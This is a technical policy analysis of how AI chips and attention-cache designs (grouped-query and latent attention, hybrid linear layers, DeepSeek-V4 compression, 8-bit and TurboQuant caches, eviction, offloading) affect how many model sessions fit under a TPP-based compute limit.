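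### How the H20 performs in practice

For long Llama sessions, the formulas give roughly 680 tokens per second for eight H20s and 550 for eight H100s, a difference of about 20%. IFP also describes the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 at running models, a figure from a 2023 SemiAnalysis article.

The H20 is much slower per chip than the H100 at reading prompts. Eight H20s need about 27 seconds to read a prompt of 131,072 tokens, by the same arithmetic that gave four seconds for eight H100s. But two fleets with equal TPP have the same total arithmetic speed, so they can in theory read the same number of prompts per hour, although each user of the H20s waits longer.

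Test results for DeepSeek's earlier models are less favourable to the H20. LMSYS, the organisation behind the open-source serving program SGLang, measured 22,300 output tokens per second on an H100 server with 2,000-token prompts (*Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism*, 2025). Its *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 output tokens per second on an H20 server with 4,096-token prompts.

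The H100 server was almost four times as fast, though the difference in prompt length favoured the H100 server and the software setups differed. These DeepSeek models have a much smaller cache than Llama, so a server can run more sessions together, and arithmetic speed matters more. Whether the H20 is better than the H100 for serving therefore depends on the model and load.

However, the H100 server has 6.7 times the TPP, so at the measured speeds, a fleet of H20s with the same TPP as a fleet of H100s would produce about 1.7 times as many tokens. TPP therefore understates the H20's relative performance even in a test where the H100 is much faster.

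The mismatch is larger when a server works for one user at a time. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 output tokens per second from a server with a newer, 141 GB version of the H20, and 384 for the B300. The B300 was only 1.42 times as fast, although it has more than 20 times the H20's TPP. LMSYS had tuned its software specifically for the H20, so an ordinary operator might see a larger difference in speed.

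### The GB300 and GB200 compared

SemiAnalysis has also tested the GB200 and GB300 against each other in racks of 72. The two have the same bandwidth and the same connections to other chips, so the GB300's advantages are its 50% larger memory and 50% faster 4-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports results from May 2026 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024. The table gives the total number of tokens that each chip processed per second, counting both prompts and answers:

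| Tokens per second for each user | GB200 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8,835 | 10,608 | 1.20 |
| 22 | 5,650 | 8,562 | 1.52 |
| 27 | 2,189 | 6,182 | 2.83 |
| 36 | 1,376 | 2,036 | 1.48 |

By TPP, a GB300 counts as 1.5 GB200s. Its serving capacity is also about 1.5 times that of a GB200 when each user receives 22 or 36 tokens per second, but the ratio is lower at 16 tokens per second and much higher at 27.

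SemiAnalysis attributes the peak of 2.83 to memory. The software assigns some chips to reading prompts and others to writing answers. On the GB200, the model's weights leave so little memory free that the reading chips must work in smaller batches, and they can't keep a large group of writing chips busy. With more memory, the GB300 rack could use 28 chips for reading and 32 for writing and handle 3,072 requests at once. The closest GB200 setups handled 256 or 512. The gain was larger than the 50% difference in memory because the extra memory allowed a more efficient arrangement of chips.

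This explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate memory, because the GB300 also has faster 4-bit arithmetic. Faster arithmetic would raise output by at most half, so it is unlikely to explain a 2.83-fold difference on its own. SemiAnalysis reports measurements for eight setups on the GB200 and six on the GB300, and the figures in the table are estimates interpolated between those measurements. A better setup for the GB200 could narrow the difference, so the choice of setups may explain some of it.

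The token rate also doesn't measure how long users wait for the first token. In SemiAnalysis's comparison of the two racks on agent work, setting up a rack for higher total output lengthened that wait.

### Processing speed has grown faster than memory

The ratio of TPP to memory also changes over time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles the ratings of 102 data-centre chips that Nvidia released from 2007 through 2025. In that data, speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.29 to 3.41 years. Over ten years, those rates would multiply speed by about 130 and memory by about eight. Among the fastest chips of each year, speed doubled every 1.32 years, and memory size and bandwidth doubled about every 2.7 years.

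The study doesn't calculate TPP, but 16-bit speed is a reasonable substitute because a chip's TPP is usually about the same at 16 bits as at lower precisions. At the rates for all 102 chips, memory per unit of TPP halves about every two and a half years. A fixed TPP limit therefore allows less memory as companies replace their chips. Under a limit of 12,000,000 TPP, a company could have 192 TB of memory with A100s from 2020, but only 58 TB with GB300s.

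A company that wants to run as many sessions as possible under a TPP limit therefore has a reason to keep its old chips, or to buy new ones with slow arithmetic and plenty of memory. The company would need more electricity and space, but a TPP limit doesn't restrict either.

The trend is too uneven to use for adjusting a TPP limit, and a drafter who did so would have been wrong about both the H200 and the GB300. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of the rise in 16-bit speed to special circuits for AI arithmetic that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The H200 has 76% more memory than the H100, with no increase in TPP. From the H100 to the GB300, TPP rose 3.8-fold and memory size 3.6-fold, but bandwidth rose only 2.4-fold.

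IFP points to another problem with comparing chip generations by TPP, which treats speeds at different precisions as equivalent even though many models can't make full use of 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300's TPP is 60,000 at 4 bits but 40,000 at 8 bits, so an operator who calculates in 8 bits can't use a third of the official figure. An H200 has no 4-bit arithmetic, but it can store weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8, which gives it much of the same saving in memory and bandwidth when it generates answers.

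Epoch AI's index for agent work suggests that TPP underrates new chips for serving. The index rates a GB300 as worth about 25 H100s, compared with 3.8 by TPP. The session formula might suggest the opposite, but it leaves out the connections between chips, which probably explain much of the difference. A rack links 72 GB300s directly, while H100s and H200s normally come in linked groups of eight. According to SemiAnalysis, connections inside the rack are 18 times as fast as those between servers. This matters most for large mixture-of-experts models that must answer quickly. IFP reports that Nvidia's claim of a 30-fold advantage for the GB200 over the H200 applies to that kind of work, and that the advantage falls to fivefold when each user receives only four tokens per second.

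TPP can therefore be a very poor measure of one kind of capacity even when it is a nearly accurate measure of another. At equal TPP, GB300s hold only slightly more full-length Llama sessions than H100s, but their capacity for agent work is far higher on Epoch AI's index.

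## Models designed to store a smaller attention cache

The session counts so far are for Llama 3.1 70B, which stores 327,680 bytes of cache per token. Some newer models store less than a thirtieth of that, so an owner who switches to one can hold more sessions on the same chips.

Some models store a smaller attention cache because of their architecture, which the developer has to build in through training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, lists three things to reduce: the size of each cache entry, the number of entries for a given length of text, and the number of layers that keep their own entries. These reductions multiply, so halving all three shrinks the cache to an eighth of its size.

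### Sharing keys and values between heads

Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, which capture different relations between tokens. In the original design, multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values, and the cache holds them all. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) describes two ways for heads to share them. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each group of heads shares one set.

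Llama 3.1 70B uses grouped-query attention. Its 64 attention heads are split into 8 groups, and the heads in each group share cached data, so the cache is an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. Without sharing, one full-length session would take 344 GB, and eight H100s would have room for one session instead of 13. The older Llama 2 13B has no sharing. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that Llama 2 13B would need 104.9 GB of cache for 128,000 tokens, compared with 41.9 GB for a Llama 3 model five times its size.

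*Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) tested three models of about 7 billion weights on a single 16 GB chip. Their cache sizes matched the formula and ranged from 512 KiB per token for LLaMA 7B, which does not share KV heads, to 56 KiB for Qwen2.5-7B. The models also split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, which widened the difference in cache size per sentence to up to 22 times. Bytes per token are therefore only roughly comparable between models.

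Sharing keys and values between attention heads somewhat reduces a model's quality. *Towards Economical Inference* attributes the loss to the model having fewer weights, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) also concludes that neither form of sharing performs as well as multi-head attention. Many developers have accepted the loss, and grouped-query attention with eight sets of keys and values per layer is now a common design.

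### Latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in 2024. For each token, a layer computes one short vector, called a latent, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values of all its heads. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the layer caches only the latent and a small extra key for the token's position. In V3, the latent has 512 numbers and the extra key has 64, so each layer stores 576 numbers per token.

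Reconstructing keys and values takes extra arithmetic. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast chips can generate text, explains that software can merge this step with neighbouring calculations, so the chip works on the latents directly. Each head then handles longer vectors and does about four times as much arithmetic per cached token as an ordinary head, whose vectors have 128 numbers. Latent attention therefore moves some of the load from memory to the arithmetic units, whose speed TPP measures.

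The saving also depends on the serving software. *KV-LTM* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model with latent attention, needs 31,104 bytes per token if the software stores the latents. If the software stores the reconstructed keys and values instead, the model needs 276,480 bytes, 8.9 times as much.

DeepSeek reports that latent attention gives quality comparable to multi-head attention. If so, it reduces the cache without the main drawback of sharing heads.

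### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B compared

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, compare the cache of DeepSeek's model with that of Llama 3.1 405B, which uses grouped-query attention. Both figures assume 16-bit numbers:

DeepSeek-V3: 61 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token

Llama 3.1 405B: 2 × 126 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes per token

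A session of 128,000 tokens takes 9.0 GB with DeepSeek-V3 and 66.1 GB with Llama. One terabyte of free memory therefore holds 111 DeepSeek sessions or 15 Llama sessions.

DeepSeek-V3's advantage is smaller on a real server because it has more weights than Llama, 671 billion compared with 405 billion. On eight H200s, with weights stored in 8 bits, DeepSeek-V3 leaves 457 GB free, enough for 50 sessions, while Llama leaves 723 GB, enough for 10. The advantage therefore falls from a factor of seven to a factor of five.

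Output rises by about as much. With its memory full, the server reads roughly 1.1 TB per step for either model, which takes just under 30 milliseconds at rated bandwidth. It would produce about 1,700 tokens per second with DeepSeek-V3 and 360 with Llama.

DeepSeek's earlier claims for V2 used a more flattering comparison. In 2024 the company reported a cache 93.3% smaller than its previous model's and up to 5.76 times the generation throughput. But it stored V2's cache at about 6 bits per number. If both caches used 16-bit numbers, the reduction would be about 82%. The smaller cache also explains only part of the higher throughput, because V2 uses 21 billion of its 236 billion weights for each token, while the older model used all 67 billion of its weights.

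### Sliding windows

A layer with sliding-window attention keeps keys and values only for the most recent tokens, so its cache stops growing once the window is full. Mistral 7B has a window of 4,096 tokens in every layer, which limits its cache to about half a gigabyte per conversation.

The model can lose information from earlier text as a result. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* measured this by hiding a key in a long text and prompting models to retrieve it. Mistral 7B failed once the key was more than about 4,090 tokens back, while Qwen2.5-7B found it at every distance tested, up to 32,000 tokens.

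Developers now usually combine windowed layers with a few layers that keep the whole conversation. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026).

*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) compares one such model, MiMo-V2-Flash, with MiniMax-M2.5, which has full attention in every layer. MiMo-V2-Flash generated 4.66 gigabits of cache per second while reading a 32,000-token prompt, and MiniMax-M2.5 generated 59.93, about 13 times as much. This rate matters to operators who send caches between data centres, but it is an imperfect guide to memory use because a model that reads prompts more slowly also generates less cache per second.

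### Layers with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention replaces a layer's growing cache with a fixed-size block of numbers, called a state, which the model updates after every token. A conversation of a million tokens takes no more space in such a layer than one of a hundred. But the state can't keep every detail, so most developers retain some ordinary attention layers, and the resulting models are called hybrids.

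Moonshot's Kimi Linear has three linear layers for every layer of latent attention. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, reports that Moonshot found this ratio gave the best balance between efficiency and accuracy.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the hybrid design with a model that used latent attention in every layer. The hybrid needed up to 75% less cache, as expected when only a quarter of the layers have one. It also generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context and scored higher on every task tested. This comparison is fairer than most because the two models shared a training recipe and the baseline already had a compact cache. However, the hybrid tested had only 48 billion weights, far fewer than the largest current models.

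Moonshot later used the design in a much larger model, Kimi K3, whose Hugging Face page lists 2.8 trillion weights and 93 layers, 69 with linear attention and 24 with latent attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that a million-token session needs about 26 GB of cache, a 107-fold reduction from the roughly 2.7 TB that a model of the same depth and width would need with ordinary attention.

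Few developers today would build the model in that comparison, because its attention heads don't share keys and values. The cache reduction is about 15-fold relative to 93 layers of grouped-query attention with eight sets of keys and values, and about fourfold relative to 93 layers of latent attention.

The saving is also much smaller in short conversations, because every session needs the full state from the start. In Kimi K3, the state uses more memory than the cache until a conversation reaches about 8,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, a session needs about 17% less memory than it would with latent attention in every layer, compared with 72% less at 128,000 tokens. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) reports that the cache outgrows the state at 768 tokens in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models.

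A fixed-size state also makes it harder to reuse computation. Conversations that begin with the same instructions can normally share the cache for them, but a state blends everything the model has read so far, so the software must save a copy at the point where the shared instructions end. Moonshot says on its Kimi website that its linear layers pose new challenges for this kind of reuse, and that it wrote software to support it.

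### Sparse attention reads less but stores as much

Sparse attention mainly reduces how much of the cache the chip reads. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model that keeps latents for every token, as V3 does, and adds a small component called an indexer. For each new token, the indexer scores all earlier tokens and selects 2,048, and the main attention step reads only those. In a conversation of 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6% of the entries. The indexer still processes the whole conversation, but with much less arithmetic than full attention.

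V3.2 stores slightly more than V3 because its indexer keeps a short key for every token. The developers of the serving program vLLM estimate that a million-token session with V3.2 takes about 90 GB at 16 bits. The same calculation gives 74 GB for V3. A server can therefore hold somewhat fewer sessions with V3.2, but it can generate answers faster because V3.2 reads less of the cache, and reading the cache takes most of the time in long conversations.

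Sparse attention on its own makes little difference to a government limit on how many agents can exist at once, but it could have a large effect on a limit on how much work they do.

DeepSeek added sparse attention to V3.1-Terminus, a model it had already trained. It trained the indexer for 1,000 steps, then trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps on 944 billion tokens. The company found no substantial loss of quality, and the new model scored four points higher on an independent test of long-context reasoning. Few customers could afford that much extra training, but an AI developer could use this method to increase the output of its existing chips without training a new model from scratch.

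### Compressing the text itself

The DeepSeek-V4 models reduce both how much cache they store and how much they read. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layer that alternate through most of the network. Layers with compressed sparse attention merge every four tokens into one cache entry, and an indexer selects which entries to read. Layers with heavily compressed attention merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read them all. Every layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent text usually matters most.

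Each entry has 512 numbers, which serve as both key and value, and the sparse layers need another 128 numbers for the indexer. Per token, a sparse layer therefore stores 640 ÷ 4 = 160 numbers, and a heavily compressed layer stores 512 ÷ 128 = 4. V4-Pro, the larger model, has 30 sparse layers and 31 heavily compressed ones:

(30 × 160 + 31 × 4) × 2 bytes = 9,848 bytes per token

That comes to 10.3 GB for a million tokens, the same as vLLM's estimate. V3.2 needs 8.7 times as much at the same precision.

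DeepSeek reports that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 10% as much cache as V3.2 and 27% as much arithmetic per token. For the smaller V4-Flash, the figures are 7% and 10%. DeepSeek also claims that V4 needs about 2% as much cache as a common form of grouped-query attention. That comparison uses 16-bit numbers for the older design, while V4 stores most of its cache in 8 bits. If both used 16 bits, V4-Pro would need about 4%.

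Merging tokens loses detail about each one, according to *deepseek v4 explained and why it matters to your wallet* (2026) by LMCache, a project that makes software for managing caches. LMCache also associates the tenfold smaller cache with a price per token only two to three times lower. Prices depend on more than hardware, but this suggests serving capacity grows much less than the cache shrinks. The chips still have to read the weights, process prompts and do the arithmetic.

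### Sharing one cache between layers

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, has the smallest cache per token of the models discussed here. Only four of its 40 layers create long-term cache entries. Most of the others reuse entries from an earlier layer, and every layer keeps a small window of recent tokens. Three of the four layers that create entries merge two tokens into each entry, and the fourth makes one entry per token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry, including its indexer key, takes 356 bytes in a format of about 4 bits per number, so the long-term cache takes 890 bytes per token.

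DeepSeek describes this as a 437-fold reduction from its first model, which stored about 389,000 bytes per token. Part of the reduction comes from the number format, since the first model's figure assumes 16-bit numbers. At 16 bits, V4.1-Flash would need 3,200 bytes per token, a reduction of about 120-fold.

It is hard to tell how much the smaller cache reduces quality. V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash, but it has almost twice as many weights and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. Either difference could hide a loss from compression. In its own tests, DeepSeek found only marginal harm from the 4-bit format.

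### The same chips with a different model

The table shows how many 128,000-token sessions fit in one terabyte of free memory. All figures except those in the last row assume 16-bit numbers. The counts for the hybrid and compressed models allow for a fixed state or window where one can be calculated.

| Model | Design | Cache bytes per token | Sessions per TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 516,096 | 15 |
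| Qwen-2.5 72B | Grouped-query | 327,680 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent | 70,272 | 111 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Hybrid linear, grouped-query | 65,536 | Up to 119 |
| Kimi K3 | Hybrid linear, latent | About 24,600 | About 300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Compressed and sparse | 9,848 | About 790 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Compressed, sparse, shared between layers | 3,200 | About 2,400 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, about 4 bits | Same | 890 | About 8,600 |

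The figure for Qwen3.6-27B comes from *Minima-KV* (2026), which points out that the model's fixed state limits how many extra sessions a smaller cache allows. The count in the table does not include that state.

These counts measure memory alone. No operator could run 8,600 long sessions per terabyte at a useful speed on current chips, because arithmetic and the connections between chips would become bottlenecks before memory did.

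The choice of model greatly affects how many sessions can be served under an existing rule. The US limit on rented computing power allows 757 H200s, enough for 94 full servers of eight chips. These servers could hold 940 sessions of 128,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 405B, 4,700 with DeepSeek-V3, and about 24,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights leave 328 GB free on each server. The aggregate TPP is the same in all three cases. V4-Pro is also much more capable than Llama 3.1 405B, so an owner who switches to it gets more sessions without worse answers.

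The multiplier depends on the model rather than the chips, and it varies with the length of the conversation, as Kimi K3's state shows. A regulator therefore couldn't assign a single multiplier even to one model.

Anyone can calculate the size of an open model's cache from its published configuration. Companies with closed models generally don't publish the number of layers, the attention design or the number format, so a regulator who knew exactly which chips such a company owned still couldn't calculate how many sessions they could hold. The company could disclose these details in confidence, but it would have to do so again whenever it changed the design. DeepSeek's cache per token, for example, shrank 27-fold at equal precision between V3.2 and V4.1-Flash, in less than a year.

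## Compressing the cache of a model already in use

An owner can also shrink the attention cache without switching models. Serving software controls how a chip stores it, so an update can change the cache's format on chips that have been running for years.

The methods differ in what they save. Saving space lets more sessions fit in memory, and saving reads (the bytes a chip must fetch for each new token) speeds up long sessions. Some methods also save arithmetic.

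| Method | Space | Reads | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the cache in 8 bits | Half | Half | Less, on chips that multiply 8-bit numbers directly |
| Storing it in about 4 bits, for example with TurboQuant | Slightly over a quarter | Slightly over a quarter | More, because of decompression |
| Dropping less useful tokens | Less | Less | Slightly less |
| Reusing the cache of shared prompts | Less, if sessions share it at the same time | Usually the same | Much less for reading prompts |
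| Moving idle caches to cheaper memory | Less | The same, plus copying | Less, if the server would otherwise read the prompt again |

### Storing the cache in 8 bits

Serving software normally stores keys and values as 16-bit numbers. In vLLM, an operator can switch to 8 bits with a single setting. An H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers directly, so it doesn't have to convert them back.

Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, measured the effect on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The time each cached token adds to generation fell to 54% of its 16-bit value, close to the ideal of 50%. But when one H100 served eight requests at once, with prompts of about 20,000 tokens, total output rose by only 14.9%, because the chip still had to fetch the weights and process the prompts.

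The 8-bit setting existed before this work, but it was unreliable for long conversations. In a test of finding a fact hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens, accuracy on H100s fell from 91% to 13%, because the chip's 8-bit circuits lose precision when they add up very many numbers. A software fix raised accuracy to 89%. The 8-bit cache now lowers scores on reasoning tests by at most one or two points.

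Nvidia has compressed the cache further on its Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300. Nvidia's *Optimizing Inference for Long Context and Large Batch Sizes* describes a 4-bit cache that takes about half the space of an 8-bit one and lowers accuracy by less than 1%. The software has to convert the numbers back to 8 bits before the attention step.

### How TurboQuant works

Keys are hard to round to 4 bits or fewer because a few of their numbers are much larger than the rest. A scale wide enough for the large numbers leaves little precision for the small ones. Many methods therefore store a separate scale for each small block of numbers, which takes extra space.

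TurboQuant, a method from Google (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), avoids most of that. It treats each key or value as a vector, which in Llama 3.1 70B is a list of 128 numbers. The software first multiplies every vector by the same random rotation matrix. This preserves each vector's length and its angles to other vectors, but spreads the large values across all 128 positions. Afterwards, the numbers in every position follow nearly the same bell curve, whatever the text was about.

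Since the developers know the curve in advance, they can compute one small codebook and use it for every vector. With 2 bits per number, the codebook has four entries, roughly ±0.04 and ±0.13 for a vector of length one. The software replaces each number with the label of the nearest entry.

This rounding makes the products that attention relies on too small on average, at 64% of their true size with a 1-bit codebook. TurboQuant therefore sets aside one bit per number to correct for the residual, the difference between the true vector and the stored one. It multiplies the residual by another random matrix and stores only the plus or minus sign of each result, along with the residual's length. From the signs and the length, the software estimates the missing part of each product so that the errors average out to zero.

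With a 4-bit codebook, the mean squared error is about 0.9% of the vector's squared length, compared with 11.7% for a 2-bit codebook. Zandieh and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an error below 1/4^b for every vector, where b is the number of bits. TurboQuant's error is at most 2.7 times that minimum, so better rounding alone can't improve on it much in the worst case. Real keys and values may be more predictable than the worst case, so other methods could still achieve a lower error on them.

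### Google's claims

In the paper, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.06 on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, both with an uncompressed cache and with one compressed to 3.5 bits per number. At 2.5 bits, it scored 49.44. A 3.5-bit cache is about 4.6 times smaller than a 16-bit one.

Google's announcement, *TurboQuant* (Zandieh and Mirrokni, 2026), makes bigger claims. It reports that the method can store the cache in 3 bits per number without harming accuracy, reduces cache memory at least sixfold, and makes one attention operation up to eight times as fast on H100s. Going from 16 bits to 3 shrinks the cache by a factor of 5.3, so a sixfold reduction from 16 bits would require slightly fewer than 3 bits per number.

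The eightfold speedup is for calculating attention scores, in which the chip compares a new token with the stored keys. It doesn't cover the values, the weights or the rest of the model. It is also the speedup of 4-bit keys over 32-bit keys, which are eight times as large. Servers normally use 16 or 8 bits.

The effect on serving would be much smaller. When eight H100s run 13 full-length sessions of Llama 3.1 70B, the keys account for 279 of the 628 GB the chips read per step. If the chips handled the keys eight times as fast and nothing else changed, total output would rise to about 1.6 times its original level.

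Other researchers have had mixed results with the method's accuracy. *AnchorKV* (2026) tested the 3.5-bit setting as originally described and found a drop of about seven points on LongBench, although a variant used in public code came close to the original quality. Agrawal and Mayer (2026), in *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving*, used someone else's implementation and found that with about 3 bits, Llama 3.1 8B's score on trivia questions fell from 91.7 to 84.8. Its summaries also got much worse, but they were equally bad at 4 bits and the researchers ran that test only once, so the code may be at fault.

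### Red Hat's tests on larger models

Most early tests of TurboQuant used small models and fairly short texts. In May 2026, Kurtić, Goin and Marques of the software company Red Hat published *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, which tested vLLM's version of TurboQuant on four models with 30 billion to more than 200 billion weights. They measured how well the models found information in long texts and solved problems in mathematics, science and programming.

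The table combines several of their results from three models. The long-text scores are for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights and texts of up to 256,000 tokens. The reasoning results are for a sister model, and the throughput figures are for Llama 3.3 70B on four H100s.

| Cache format | Tokens that fit, relative to 16 bits | Long-text score | Reasoning accuracy | Throughput, relative to 16 bits |
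|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 | 45.8 | Baseline | 100% |
| Ordinary 8 bits | 2 | 43.1 | Over 98% of baseline | About 100% |
| TurboQuant, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values | 2.4 | 43.0 | Over 98% of baseline | 75% |
| TurboQuant, 4 bits | Up to 3.4 | 42.3 | 96% of baseline | 75% |
| TurboQuant, 3 bits | Up to 3.7 | 31.2 | About 20 points lower | 66% |

Compressing the cache to 3 bits per number lowered scores considerably in these tests, contrary to Google's claim. The largest model, MiniMax-M2.7, was affected less but still lost up to about eight points on hard problems. Errors seem to build up over long texts and long chains of reasoning, which would explain why earlier tests didn't detect them.

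The throughput figures are for prompts of 256 to 4,096 tokens, a poor setting for TurboQuant because short conversations have small caches. Compression was more useful when the researchers sent 300 requests as fast as possible. With a 16-bit cache, the Llama server ran out of memory and the slowest 1% of users waited about 17 seconds or longer for a first token. That figure was under 3.5 seconds with TurboQuant and 1.3 seconds with the ordinary 8-bit cache. Kurtić and colleagues therefore recommend 8 bits as the default.

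### Why decompression can cancel the gain

The chip can't multiply TurboQuant's codes directly. For every new token, it has to fetch the codes for the whole conversation, look up the numbers they represent and convert those numbers to 16 bits before the attention step. This work grows with the cache, so it is greatest in the long conversations where compression saves the most memory reads.

*Read What Matters* (2026) timed the attention step of one layer on an Nvidia A10G, a smaller data-centre chip, with 8,192 tokens in the cache. With TurboQuant, the chip read 59% fewer bytes from memory but took three times as long, 0.154 milliseconds instead of 0.051.

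Even if compression slows each step, a server can produce more tokens overall if many more sessions share that step. *D-Quant* (2026), which proposes another low-bit format, compared servers running as many sessions as they could hold. Throughput was 564 tokens per second with the compressed cache and 160 with the 16-bit cache, a 3.5-fold gain despite the extra computation.

### AMD's faster version

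Decompression time also depends on the quality of the code. *Productionizing TurboQuant on AMD GPUs for KV-Cache-Bound LLM Inference* (Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues, June 2026) describes a version for AMD's accelerators. It replaces the random rotation with a more regular one that chips can calculate quickly, and applies it only to the keys. It also drops the one-bit correction, because at 4 bits accuracy was better when all the bits went to the codebook.

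AMD worked mostly on the code that decompresses the cache and calculates attention. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and 64 requests at once, the public version of TurboQuant produced 32% as much output as a 16-bit cache on the same chips. AMD's best version used the same compression method but produced 95%, about three times as much, because its code was better.

With prompts of 32,000 tokens, AMD's version was 16% faster than the 16-bit cache, while an ordinary 8-bit cache was 37.5% faster. AMD's results therefore agree with Red Hat's finding that 8 bits is the better choice when the cache fits in memory.

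TurboQuant did much better when the 8-bit cache no longer fit in memory. AMD simulated 100 agent conversations, 32 at a time, on two MI355X chips. With an 8-bit cache, the server kept deleting conversations to make room and then had to process their text again. The cache held only 5.3% of the text the server needed, compared with 67.7% under TurboQuant. With TurboQuant, total throughput was 1.63 times as high, and the median wait for a first token fell from 13.9 seconds to 0.89 seconds. AMD sells the chips and chose a workload that favours compression, but such workloads are common among agents.

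### Dropping less useful tokens

Software can also delete some tokens from the cache, a method called eviction, instead of storing every token less precisely. It typically keeps the most recent tokens and those that have received the most attention so far. Eviction reduces both the space the cache takes up and the amount of data the chip has to read. *DropKV* (2026) reports that its version raised the number of conversations a chip could run at once by 1.75 to 6.87 times at 128,000 tokens, depending on the model.

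The software may delete something the model later needs. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* warns that quality can drop suddenly if the answer depends on an arbitrary passage in the text. In Agrawal and Mayer's tests, a method that kept a quarter of the tokens made Llama 3.1 8B slightly better at answering questions about several documents, perhaps because it removed distractions. But it lowered the model's summary scores by 15%.

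Eviction can also make output figures misleading. *SkipKV* (2025) found that models wrote longer answers to reasoning problems when one eviction method compressed their cache. A server's tokens per second could therefore rise by a larger percentage than the number of problems it solves per second. Accuracy also fell more when a chip handled ten problems at once than when it handled one.

Removing tokens from the cache doesn't always free memory either. Serving software usually reserves memory in blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and can't free a block while any token in it remains. *vToken* (2026) proposes software that moves the remaining tokens together so that other sessions can use the emptied blocks.

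### Reusing the cache of shared prompts

A server can reuse the cache of text that requests have in common, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot, without changing the answers. This especially helps agents, because they resend the growing conversation at every turn. In the coding sessions AMD studied, about 95% of the text was the same as in the previous turn.

Reusing the cache mainly saves arithmetic. If 95% of a 131,072-token prompt for Llama 3.1 70B is already cached, eight H100s can process the prompt in about a third of a second instead of four seconds.

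How much space this saves depends on how much text users share. If every user of the eight H100s has a full-length session and all the sessions share the first 12,000 tokens, the server can hold 14 sessions instead of 13. If they have chats of 2,048 tokens that share the first 1,000, it can hold about 1,660 instead of 849. The chips usually still read the shared part separately for each session, so this doesn't speed up generation the way a smaller cache does.

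### Moving idle caches to cheaper memory

A server can also move the cache of an idle session, such as an agent waiting for a program to finish, to ordinary memory or a disk. A typical connection between a processor and an accelerator carries about 64 GB per second, roughly a fiftieth of the H100's memory bandwidth. That is too slow for generating text, but it can restore a 43 GB cache in about 0.7 seconds, much faster than reading the prompt again.

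Moving caches to ordinary memory therefore increases the number of agents that can be in progress at once more than the number that can generate text simultaneously. The owner can add this memory, which TPP doesn't count, without buying another accelerator.

*4-bit KV Caching in LMCache* (Rana, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this method combined with TurboQuant on two MI355X chips. The test replayed recorded coding sessions for 20 minutes, with 32 users who each had about 100,000 tokens of context. With 128 GB of ordinary memory for the cache, the server completed 385 requests using TurboQuant and 189 using a 16-bit cache. Copying caches back and forth took only 4 to 6% of the time.

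The researchers had limited the high-bandwidth memory available for the cache so that it would overflow. When they doubled the ordinary memory to 256 GB, the 16-bit cache completed about as many requests as TurboQuant, though its users waited longer. An 8-bit cache did better than TurboQuant with 68 GB of ordinary memory, but worse with 34 GB or less. The better format therefore depended on how much ordinary memory the server had, even with the same chips and model.

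### The 70B example with a 4-bit cache

In the best case, a 4-bit cache on a server with eight H100s running Llama 3.1 70B would shrink a session of 131,072 tokens from 43 GB to 10.7 GB. The 570 GB left after the weights could then hold 53 sessions instead of 13. The US limit of 12,000,000 TPP allows 94 such servers, so their total would rise from 1,222 sessions to 4,982.

The chips read about as much per step as before, 639 GB instead of 628, because more sessions now fill the same memory. A step still takes about 24 milliseconds, of which the arithmetic needs about 3. Total output therefore rises fourfold, from about 550 tokens per second to 2,200.

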